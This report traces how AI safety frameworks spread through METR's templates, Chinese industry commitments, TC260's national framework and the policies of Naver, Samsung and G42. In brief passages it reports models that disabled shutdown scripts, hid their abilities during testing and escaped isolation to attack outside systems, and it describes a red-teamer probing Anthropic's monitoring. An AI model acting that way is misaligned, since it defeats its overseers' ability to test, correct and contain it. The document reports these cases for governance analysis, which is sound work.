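
METR also offers to support companies that are considering a framework, and it has written two templates. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones. They start with benchmarks that are easy to run and check that their model scores well below the leading models of early 2024. For biology, METR suggests a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols on which human experts score 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. The company sets its own limit for the test score. If the model reaches any of the benchmark limits, or if the company trains it specially on chemical or biological data, the framework requires fuller tests and safeguards.

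Under these fuller measures, the company repeats its tests whenever effective compute grows fourfold, and at least every six months. Anthropic had adopted the same two intervals in October 2024. The template cites a paper from December 2024, so it was finished after that, and METR probably took the numbers from Anthropic and offered them to other developers.

G42 is the company most likely to have used this template. It says it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". The template calls for a yearly outside audit of compliance, and G42 promised annual external reviews when it launched its framework in February 2025. However, the idea could have come from SaferAI, and annual audits are ordinary corporate practice.

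Magic's policy has a similar two-stage design, with benchmarks first and detailed tests later. But Magic published it in mid-2024, before some of the research that the template cites, so Magic cannot have copied this version of the template. It may have followed METR's 2023 guidance, which already included advice on simpler policies for companies behind the frontier.

The second template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is in the public domain, so a company can copy it without giving credit. METR based it mainly on the EU code of practice and secondarily on its own survey of company frameworks, and added California's law as a source in November 2025. METR also issued an earlier version in French and simplified Chinese.

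None of the twelve companies can have used the second template for its first framework. METR based the template's earliest version on the third draft of the EU code, which came out in March 2025, and all twelve companies had published at least a draft framework by then.

OpenAI says its approach draws on METR's original proposal, and parts of OpenAI's later compliance document closely resemble the template. Both documents call for a review every six months and list the same three exceptions in the same order. The company can skip the review if the model's capabilities have not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

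OpenAI and METR probably both drew on the EU code. OpenAI cites the code for the third exception, and OpenAI's definition of cyber offence includes four examples that METR's lacks. OpenAI also left out METR's more distinctive suggestions, such as running tests at every doubling of effective compute and setting a cyber threshold for models that can solve, half the time, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR's template may have helped OpenAI's lawyers to interpret the code, but the text does not show that they used it.

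METR's survey of frameworks could also have served as a template, since it lists elements for companies to include. Between March and December 2025, the number of elements METR counted as present rose from 84 to 89 out of 108. But four of the five additions were at NVIDIA, Cohere and Meta, and METR's index shows no revised framework from any of them, so METR probably read the same texts more generously.

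SaferAI's published scores could also spread practices between companies, because a company can see which practices earned a rival 90%. SaferAI is known to have helped write only one framework, G42's, and no company appears to have said that it revised its policy to raise its score.

### Whom the companies name

The table lists documented contacts at seven of the twelve companies. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA may have had similar help.

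| Company | Named contact | What the contact involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR and Paul Christiano; the Frontier Model Forum | Advice on the first policy and its tests; discussions with other companies about which capabilities to cover |
| OpenAI | METR; the Frontier Model Forum | The original proposal; feedback used in assessing risks |
| Google DeepMind | METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government | Sources that informed its 2024 framework |
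| G42 | METR and SaferAI | Help with governance and risk mitigation |
| Meta | METR; the Frontier Model Forum | Trial risk assessments; membership |
| Amazon | METR; the Frontier Model Forum | Trial risk assessments; membership |
| Microsoft | The Frontier Model Forum | Membership |

These contacts do not prove that anyone changed a framework. A company may thank a respected evaluator whose advice changed nothing, or not mention an adviser who rewrote much of the text. METR lists Meta among its partners, but the second version of Meta's framework emphasises the processes and expertise the company had built up in its own research and products.

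The absence of an organization's name is also weak evidence that it wasn't involved, because its work may be confidential. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes a six-level confidentiality system that covers the organization's relationships with companies and its policy work.

Comparing the companies is slightly more informative if we exclude the three whose frameworks METR used to draw up its checklist. Among the rest, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 have documented contacts, and their frameworks include an average of 8.75 of the checklist's nine elements. The other five companies' frameworks include an average of 5.4.

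Resources could explain much of this gap, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can afford large safety and legal teams. But G42, which was neither a leading developer nor a member of the Forum, had all nine elements after METR and SaferAI advised it. A company that takes METR's advice will tend to do well on METR's checklist, so the comparison suggests that advisers helped to spread the outline, but it does not show that they made the commitments stronger.

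Competitors can discuss their frameworks directly at the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic said in October 2024 that conversations there had helped it decide which capabilities to prioritise. Three of the Forum's six members, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published frameworks three months after the Forum's paper on framework components. They may have followed the paper, but they may also have helped to shape it as members, and the Seoul deadline explains the timing just as well.

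Government institutes are part of the same network. Britain's AI Security Institute funds METR and works with it as a partner. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. METR, which first proposed AI safety frameworks, also has a paid contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. The AI Office receives companies' frameworks.

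### People who changed jobs

Holden Karnofsky is the clearest example of someone who carried the idea between organisations. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" the basic idea. METR credited him with help on framing and language. About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of the policy.

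Karnofsky's account is much stronger evidence than an acknowledgement, because he says he pushed for the changes for about a year and takes significant responsibility for them. He helped design the original idea and later led the removal of Anthropic's implied promise to pause. He hopes other companies will adopt similar policies, so he may also help spread the revised version to them.

Christiano has worked with an evaluator, a company and a government. METR credits him with much of the "intellectual content and design" of responsible scaling policies. In 2023 he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His part in the original design is documented, but there is no comparable evidence that he changed any company's framework while in government.

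Many other people have moved between these organisations. Some movement is inevitable because safety research is a small profession, and a change of job does not show that the person brought a policy with them.

### What companies gain from shared testers

METR now says it "previously" worked on the design of frameworks. Its current work is mostly measurement and assessment, and it has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, all of these companies except Amazon let METR test internal models, see the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR examined what harm AI agents could do inside a company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

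Asking the same questions at four companies makes the answers easier to compare than results from tests that each company designs and reports itself. An outside specialist can also find problems that employees have missed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining himself as an evil version of Claude trying to operate without getting caught. METR says he discovered several new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring and security systems. METR has also tested OpenAI's monitoring, so it can use what it learns at one company when testing another, within the limits of confidentiality.

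### Shared mistakes and doubtful independence

An adviser to several companies can also spread a mistake among them. Karnofsky now thinks that METR's 2023 text overestimated how much the world would learn about risk from capability tests. Anthropic's experience supports this view. More than nine months after activating its third-level safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Other companies that rely on capability thresholds could face the same problem.

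Karnofsky also says that overambitious requirements got into the original proposals because he assumed companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would "push back on what wasn't". If the companies assumed that the experts knew what was necessary, nobody was checking whether the plan could work. METR did warn companies about the idea's main weakness in 2023, when it said that the science was very new and that tests might miss dangers or raise constant false alarms.

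Dependence on access is harder to avoid. In the 2026 exercise, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR used. Companies also give METR free use of their models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to provide access as one factor that would determine how much auditing METR does. An evaluator in this position might soften a criticism to keep its access or, more subtly, study only the questions that companies are happy to have answered.

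METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies and does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It also says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. These rules deal well with financial pressure but less well with METR's dependence on companies for access, because a company can still decline to take part in the next assessment.

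METR also has a possible conflict of interest with Anthropic, because it helped design the company's policy and now reviews risk reports written under it. Anthropic wants its external reviewers to be "disinterested", and a former adviser may not qualify. The best argument in METR's favour is that it publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its review of the August 2026 risk report. SaferAI, which advised and scored G42, has a similar conflict.

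METR also avoids presenting its templates as a standard, calling them "illustrative only", and says that listing a company's framework is not an endorsement. In the November 2025 template, METR says it does not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could still copy the text and benefit from METR's reputation without mentioning that warning.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards define when and how extensively a company must involve outside experts. Such rules would give companies less freedom to choose the questions and the timing, and would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

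## Whether Chinese commitments came from Seoul or from domestic sources

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The text resembles the Seoul commitments on testing, transparency and safety staff, but it has no thresholds for intolerable risk and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. The commitments are probably a case of localisation, in which a country reshapes an imported policy to fit its own institutions, though the imported part may have come from Washington as much as from Seoul.

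The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business, as well as Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list. Moonshot did not sign. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, drafted the commitments and released them through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, counts 22 signatories by January 2026.

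### The two texts clause by clause

The table lists the eight Seoul undertakings, from the copy in AGORA, beside the closest passages in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which has six numbered commitments.

| Seoul undertaking | Nearest Chinese passage | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the life cycle | Risk management throughout development and deployment; tests before each release or update (1, 2) | Close |
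| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | "Realistic safety risk baselines" (1) | Weak |
| III. Explain how safeguards keep risk below the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | Processes for identifying and reducing risks; security for data and infrastructure (1, 3, 4) | Partial |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | None | None |
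| V. Keep improving the methods | Research on the safety of AI agents and robots (6) | Partial |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | A safety leader and a specialist team (1) | Close |
| VII. Be open about how the company carries this out | Disclosure of safety measures and of what the model can and cannot do (5) | Close |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders are involved | A general acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" (preamble) | Weak |

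The Chinese text also lacks an equivalent of the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by a set date. Its signatories agreed to have a safety team, run tests and disclose what they do, but they did not agree to state in advance what would make them stop.

In other respects the Chinese companies promised more. Their commitments apply to AI models in general, not just to frontier models. They also agreed to look for poisoned training data (data that someone has tampered with to make a model misbehave), encrypt operational data, run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure, and prepare for security incidents. They promised "appropriate" safety measures when they release open-source models, a subject the Seoul text does not cover, but they did not specify those measures.

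Both texts include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In the Seoul text, the aim is to find "severe and novel threats", while the Chinese text focuses on general reasoning and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could meet the Chinese commitment by checking that its model gives reliable medical advice, without testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

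### What the Chinese wording adds

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, gives the text in Chinese and English in its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). This July 2025 version revises the sixth commitment, but its English wording of the first five is almost the same as in the December version. Its Chinese text is therefore probably a good guide to the original wording of those five.

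In the Chinese text, the "baselines" look even less like Seoul's thresholds. A company sets a 基线 (baseline) that suits its "actual needs", which sounds more like an internal quality standard than a limit on intolerable risk. The text uses neither 阈值, the usual Chinese word for a threshold, nor 红线, "red line".

On transparency, the original Chinese text is closer to the Seoul commitments than the official English translation is. The Seoul signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use. The Chinese companies promised to publicly disclose (公开披露) their models' functions, fields of use and limitations. In the official English translation, this becomes a weaker promise to provide "clear information".

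The data and infrastructure provisions also look less like additions in Chinese, because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese drafter writing about AI 安全 would naturally include encryption and penetration tests, while an English-speaking one might leave them to another department.

The Chinese and English versions also differ on whose trust the companies want. In the Chinese, self-discipline helps them gain the trust of society (社会信任). In the English, it helps them gain the trust of "the international community" (July 2025) or "the global community" (December). CAICT seems to have wanted foreigners to notice the commitments while presenting them at home as ordinary industry self-regulation.

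### The case for Seoul

The fullest argument for Seoul's influence is *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Singer finds similar promises and "sometimes identical language" in the Seoul and Chinese commitments, and concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He also reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. Only Zhipu signed at the time, but several others may have seen the text or at least known what was in it.

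Singer thinks this follows a pattern. China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Communist Party's language, before it joins the international one. It announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Bletchley in November 2023. Singer believes an idea needs recognisably Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy in China.

Later events fit the pattern fairly well. Singer suggested on 28 January 2025 that more Chinese companies might sign the Seoul commitments, and ten days later the British government's updated list included 01.AI and MiniMax. Both had signed the domestic Chinese commitments in December 2024, but the date they agreed to the Seoul commitments is uncertain.

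There is also evidence that CAICT knew the Western frameworks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT asked signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. When it encouraged them to share their methods, it pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The request came after the signing, so it does not prove that the drafters used those documents.

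A mistake in CAICT's 2026 report hints that its staff had at least read OpenAI's framework. The report describes version 2 of the framework as covering persuasion and allowing OpenAI to deploy only models of medium risk or below. Both features belong to the December 2023 version, which was in force when CAICT drafted the commitments. CAICT's staff may have studied that version and never updated their notes, or they may have taken the description from somebody else.

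Most of the language that the Chinese text shares with the Seoul text is older than Seoul, which weakens Singer's argument. The Seoul text opens with eight best practices that repeat the eight commitments American companies made to the White House in July 2023, in the same order and nearly the same words. Those commitments already included the red-teaming promise and the list of capabilities, limitations and uses. The Seoul text added thresholds, the promise not to deploy, and the duty to publish a framework, but the Chinese text has none of these.

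One small difference in wording even suggests that the Chinese text drew on the White House commitments rather than the Seoul ones. The American companies promised to help address "society's greatest challenges", which became "the world's greatest challenges" in Seoul. The Chinese text refers to challenges facing society. The word "society" is very common in Chinese official prose, so this proves little by itself. But CAICT could have written everything that its text shares with the Seoul commitments after reading only the White House ones.

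### The case for domestic roots

Chinese industry bodies were writing voluntary pledges well before METR proposed safety frameworks. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same industry alliance, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations on AI and wrote a joint pledge of industry self-discipline. Singer says their recommendations became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT had its own AI security framework by 2022, a year before Anthropic's.

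These pledges work differently from Western ones because of who backs them. A pledge drafted by a Chinese ministry's think tank may be an early version of a regulation, so a company has good reason to sign it and to show that it is complying, whereas an American company that signs a voluntary commitment may expect the next government to ignore it.

Chinese law explains several of the differences between the Chinese and Seoul commitments. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already required companies to improve the accuracy of their training data and protect what users type in, and the third Chinese commitment includes much the same requirements. Law may also explain why the Chinese text, unlike the Seoul one, does not promise ways for users to tell whether sound or images are AI-generated. China's rules on deepfakes already required labels, so companies had little need to promise them.

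National standards are another possible source. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, three months before the commitments. It covered many of the same subjects, including data security and the security of AI systems.

A domestic origin explains the institutions and the additions better than it explains the timing. The alliance could have written a general AI safety pledge in 2022 or 2023, but it wrote one in the year of the Seoul summit, after foreign officials had approached Chinese companies. A domestic origin also does not easily explain why the disclosure promise covers the same three subjects as the American one.

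### Localisation, and the records that would test it

Localisation explains both sets of facts. CAICT probably borrowed the parts of Western commitments that Chinese companies could easily accept, such as safety teams and red-teaming, added the security duties that Chinese officials already cared about, and left out the thresholds. Singer plausibly suggests that the thresholds were omitted because the government wanted to show that it supported AI after years of harsh regulation of technology companies, and red lines could have looked too restrictive.

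There are other possible reasons. Chinese models mostly trailed the leading American ones in 2024, so thresholds for catastrophic risk may have seemed premature. The drafters may also have thought that the state, not a company, should decide when a risk is intolerable. Seventeen companies also had to agree on the text, and a promise not to release a model is the hardest kind to agree on.

CAICT's drafts from 2024 would distinguish between these explanations. If a draft from before May already had most of the six commitments, Seoul could have had little influence on them. If an early draft had thresholds that were later removed, that would be strong evidence of localisation, and comments on the draft might show whether officials or companies objected. The Chinese text of December 2024 would also help, because the July version may have changed more than the English suggests.

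Interviews could supply the missing evidence. British and Korean officials know which Chinese companies they approached and what those companies said. A company that declined for political reasons but liked the text might have suggested a domestic version to CAICT. Zhipu's policy staff would be especially useful to interview because Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and belonged to the group that signed CAICT's. The best question for CAICT's drafters would be which foreign documents they consulted. CAICT's 2026 report describes the Seoul commitments separately and does not mention any influence, but a government think tank has little reason to credit a foreign pledge.

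### Disclosures and the disputed second round

In July 2025, eighteen companies disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments. CAICT counted 43 practices, including safety team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. One example from each company for each of the six commitments would have made 108, so 43 is about 40% of a complete set, though one practice could cover several commitments.

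This is more follow-up than the hosts of the Seoul summit gave the commitments made there, since they never set up a common place for companies to report. But the disclosures covered existing practice, like the policies that companies sent the British government in 2023, and CAICT does not seem to have checked the disclosures. In January 2026 it was still recommending tests to verify them in future.

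CAICT does test models itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises its results for fifteen open-source coding models from three signatories, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one controllable. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results. Readers therefore cannot compare a company's disclosures with the results for its models.

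CnAISDA released the revised commitments later the same month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls this a second round and says DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from it. Others respond that the second round was only a plan for follow-up work, which companies had no reason to sign yet. The published text partly supports these critics. It says the commitments were launched by CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions, not AI companies. It also lists no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that the company had turned against the commitments.

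AI Frontiers says the revision put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. It added a promise to the sixth commitment, to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk settings, but removed the December text's reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the closest the commitments had come to mentioning the risk of losing control of AI. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation and public education about AI.

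### The national framework from 1.0 to 3.0

The companies' pledge no longer mentioned control, but national guidance was covering the subject more. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024.

- **Version 1.0 (2024)** set out principles, types of risk and countermeasures, but had only the general idea of grading AI systems.
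- **Version 2.0 (2025)** introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about the misuse of open-source models and about loss of control.
- **Version 3.0 (2026)** made preventing loss of control part of one of its five main principles, and called for research into agreed rules for catastrophic risks.

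In Version 3.0, TC260 also draws on recent incidents, describing models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, and broke out of isolation to attack real outside systems and improve their test scores. It warns that people can remove the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that developers cannot then repair every copy. Much of this evidence appears to come from foreign laboratories, so Chinese officials are learning from other countries' experience even where they write their own rules.

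TC260's grading still differs from a capability threshold because it considers where and how widely people use a system, as well as how intelligent it is. A mediocre model that helps run hundreds of hospitals could therefore rank high. The same model would never reach a threshold under most Western frameworks, because it could not help anyone build a weapon. TC260's approach is better suited to ordinary large-scale failures, and probably less suited to a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it.

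Promoting innovation is still the "first priority" in version 3.0, and the framework is not legally binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that China's internet regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules. This gives companies time to adapt, but a company that ignored the guidance on loss of control would not necessarily be penalized.

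### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

Thresholds reached China through researchers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to recent Chinese and foreign models.

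The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risks. The red lines express the same idea as Seoul's second undertaking. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer can deploy a model with routine monitoring. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The companies had left out this if-then commitment seven months earlier.

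Chen and colleagues found no model beyond a red line in any of seven areas:

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
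| Collusion between AI systems | No red line crossed |

The biological result resembles those that led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards. Chen and colleagues had no authority over most of the models they tested, so they could only call for more detailed work.

The laboratory departed in part from METR's design. It assesses each risk by where people deploy the model, who or what poses the threat, and which capability makes the harm possible. The project's website, AI45Lab, also lists severity and likelihood scales like those in older risk management standards. Some of the tools were foreign, including Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software.

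Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from February, made the cyberattack tests more complex, studied agents that change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce the risks. It covered only five areas, leaving out collusion, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Concordia AI had run the biological and chemical evaluation for the first report, according to the acknowledgments of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

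Concordia AI is the clearest example of an organization spreading safety frameworks within China, much like METR in the West. It helped write the Shanghai framework, and in 2026 it worked on another with Zhipu. Weibing Wang, an author of the Shanghai report, is also one of Concordia AI's contributors to the document with Zhipu.

### What the companies that signed both pledges have published

Zhipu has done the most of the three. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared with leading American models. Zhipu said the model would help defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were public. The company delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk before the staged release, according to *GLM-5.3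 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

No published threshold had required the delay. Zhipu seems to have decided that this particular model was too risky for an ordinary release. This is a better sign than a framework that nobody follows, but outsiders could not have known beforehand what would trigger a delay.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, might address this. It lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu, but it is unclear whether Zhipu has adopted the framework as its own policy. If it has, Zhipu has fulfilled its main Seoul promise about 21 months late, and the number of companies with frameworks rises to at least fourteen. If it has not, Zhipu's staff have helped write good advice that the company is not bound to follow. Either way, Zhipu restrained a release before it helped write the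 rules, which is the opposite of ceremonial adoption.

MiniMax and 01.AI do not appear to have published a safety framework by early December 2026. They may be among the eighteen companies that disclosed practices to CAICT, but that would fulfil the domestic commitments, not the Seoul ones. Signing a second pledge with stricter terms seems to have changed little for these two companies.

### Whether safety means compliance

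Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that leading Chinese laboratories generally see safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority of their own. The report is based partly on conversations at the Shanghai conference, where several people blamed American restrictions on computing power for leaving less of it for safety tests. That may be partly true, but it is also a convenient argument for companies that want the restrictions lifted.

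The law Chinese companies comply with is mainly about content. Before launching a generative AI service, a company has to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, who are most concerned about illegal or politically sensitive output. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found in November 2025 that Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus on frontier risks. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Western frameworks exist mostly to prepare for dangers of that kind.

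This began to change in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes how CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February. Zhipu's staged release and Moonshot's limits on hacking ability also went beyond content rules. Both companies' models were approaching the frontier in cybersecurity, so the companies may have been responding more to their models' abilities than to any pledge, foreign or domestic.

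Companies that focus on compliance can also adopt frontier safety practices if the rules begin to require them. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). DeepSeek's December policy relies on such a committee and requires at least seven members, the same minimum as in China's 2023 general rules on ethics review. DeepSeek's tiers and red lines resemble those in foreign frameworks, but the committee that applies them almost certainly comes from Chinese law.

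## How Korean and Emirati companies adapted the model

Companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each adapted the model themselves, whereas in China a ministry's think tank reshaped foreign commitments for the whole industry. The companies' results varied widely. G42 stayed close to METR's design. Naver borrowed a testing schedule and later shifted its focus from models to services. Samsung wrote about phones and appliances, and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing when METR counted in December 2025.

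### Naver's schedule and release rule

Naver published its framework on 17 June 2024, four weeks after the Seoul summit and almost eight months before the deadline. Naver (2024) covers two dangers, each with a different tool. The first danger is loss of control, which Naver defines as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second is misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons.

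Naver's schedule for testing loss-of-control risk depends on the type of model. It aims to test "frontier" models every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. "Hyperscale" models have no schedule, and Naver will decide on one for "future" models when it knows what they can do.

Naver probably took both numbers from Google, whose first framework used the same pair a month earlier, though Naver does not credit Google.

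Naver did change what the sixfold increase refers to. A sixfold increase in "performance" is hard to define, because a model that scores 20% on a test can never score six times as much. Naver suggests using computing power as an indicator. At the eightfold annual growth that Amodei described in 2023, computing power rises only about 1.7 times in three months, so the quarterly test would nearly always come first. The sixfold trigger would matter only if Naver suddenly trained a much larger model.

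Naver also does not say which test results would be alarming or what it would do about them. It isn't clear which of its models need quarterly tests. The framework requires a test every three months for frontier models and none for hyperscale models, but in August 2024 Naver (2024) described its main model, HyperCLOVA X, as both a "frontier AI model" and a "hyper-scale" one.

The rule for misuse is more definite:

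| | Low need for safety guardrails | High need for safety guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has taken further safety measures |
| **Special purpose** | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

If a public chatbot could explain how to make a nerve agent, Naver would withhold it until guardrails blocked that ability. If Naver built a version specifically for chemical work and it still needed strong guardrails, Naver would not release it at all. It says such cases may exist "in theory". The rule depends on a system's purpose and its need for guardrails. Naver does not specify a level of ability that would put a model in one category or another, which is probably why METR found no capability thresholds.

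Naver's framework is most distinctly Korean in its testing material. The company wants to evaluate language models with local data, and it helped build Korean datasets on social bias and sensitive questions. These datasets can reveal stereotypes that English tests would miss, but they do not measure whether a model can help make a weapon or escape control.

Some of Naver's safety work predates the summit. The company had run a red team since 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. In January 2024 it set up a Future AI Center that reported directly to its chief executive, according to the same newspaper's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. The summit therefore probably influenced the form and timing of Naver's framework more than the company's decision to work on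 safety.

### From models to services

Two years later, Naver rewrote its policy around the services people use. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July, gives three reasons: Naver is adding AI across its services; those services increasingly combine several models, including other companies' models; and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

Naver now sorts risks by whom they affect (users, other members of society, or the businesses around its AI services) and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value, or fair treatment). The precautions depend on the service's field, reach and likely impact:

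- **High impact in a field the AI Basic Act treats as high-risk:** Naver assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating safety afterwards.
- **Low impact in such a field, or high impact elsewhere:** Naver puts safety measures suited to the service in place in advance.
- **Low impact and narrow use in an ordinary field:** Naver sets suitable measures, then responds to problems after launch.

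Naver says it will determine whether each service meets its safety standards, but none of the possible outcomes is a refusal to deploy, and it does not promise to withhold a service that fails.

Judging services makes sense because the same model can do more damage giving medical advice than recommending shoes, and two models that are safe separately may fail when a service combines them. The approach resembles TC260's grading in China. But it is poorly suited to dangers that come from a model's own abilities. If a Naver service relies on another company's model, Naver may also be relying on that company's tests for catastrophic risks.

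The new framework does not mention loss of control, biochemical weapons or the three-month schedule. Naver says it built on the misuse risks from the 2024 framework, but it does not explain what happened to the half on loss of control. The company has evidently kept the 2024 framework in circulation, because the current copy lists Naver's AI Safety Center, founded only in March 2026, as its manager. Naver now calls that version a "beta", though the English text does not use that label.

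If the 2024 rules still apply, Naver now has one policy for models and another for services. If version 2.0 replaced them, Naver has dropped its testing schedule and its only rule against release without announcing either change. Dropping them unannounced would fit Zhu's finding that companies often fail to disclose where they have weakened a framework.

Naver has made its internal process more detailed. Service teams carry out the policy with guidance from the AI Safety Center, and the board makes the final decisions, as it did in 2024. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver has already applied its new review process to its AI Tab product, from design to launch. This is some evidence that Naver uses the process, though it comes from the company's own account.

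### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* describes in five pages how the company checks AI that runs on consumer electronics. Samsung keeps records of its data and models, tests each model for problems such as toxic language, bias and untruthfulness, and compares the results with those of reference models. A red team then attacks the system in an isolated environment. If it finds a weakness, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the testers plan a new assessment.

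Red-teaming and threat modelling also appear in Western safety frameworks, but Samsung says it built its process on its existing security procedures. Samsung's document has no capability thresholds, no section on weapons and no conditions for stopping development. The promise Samsung made in Seoul seems to have influenced the document's title and timing more than its contents, which is roughly what the theory that organisations copy each other to gain legitimacy predicts. Still, the testing process is specific enough to be useful for the risks it covers.

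Samsung says on its *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, that it fulfilled its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing its framework around the Paris summit. That pledge was more general than the separate Seoul commitments, which AGORA lists Samsung Electronics as having also signed. Samsung may have kept the pledge without keeping the stricter commitments.

Samsung has other checks that a list of framework elements would not cover. Its AI Governance Council reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive, and its home appliances business holds an outside certificate for AI management. Samsung also says it now tests generative AI for "dangerous information", which could include help with weapons, but it does not say what result would block a product.

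### G42's close copy

G42's framework has every element on METR's list, and most of its structure would be familiar to a reader of Google's or Anthropic's. It has two thresholds, for biological threats and cyberattacks, and two sets of safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the levels:

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
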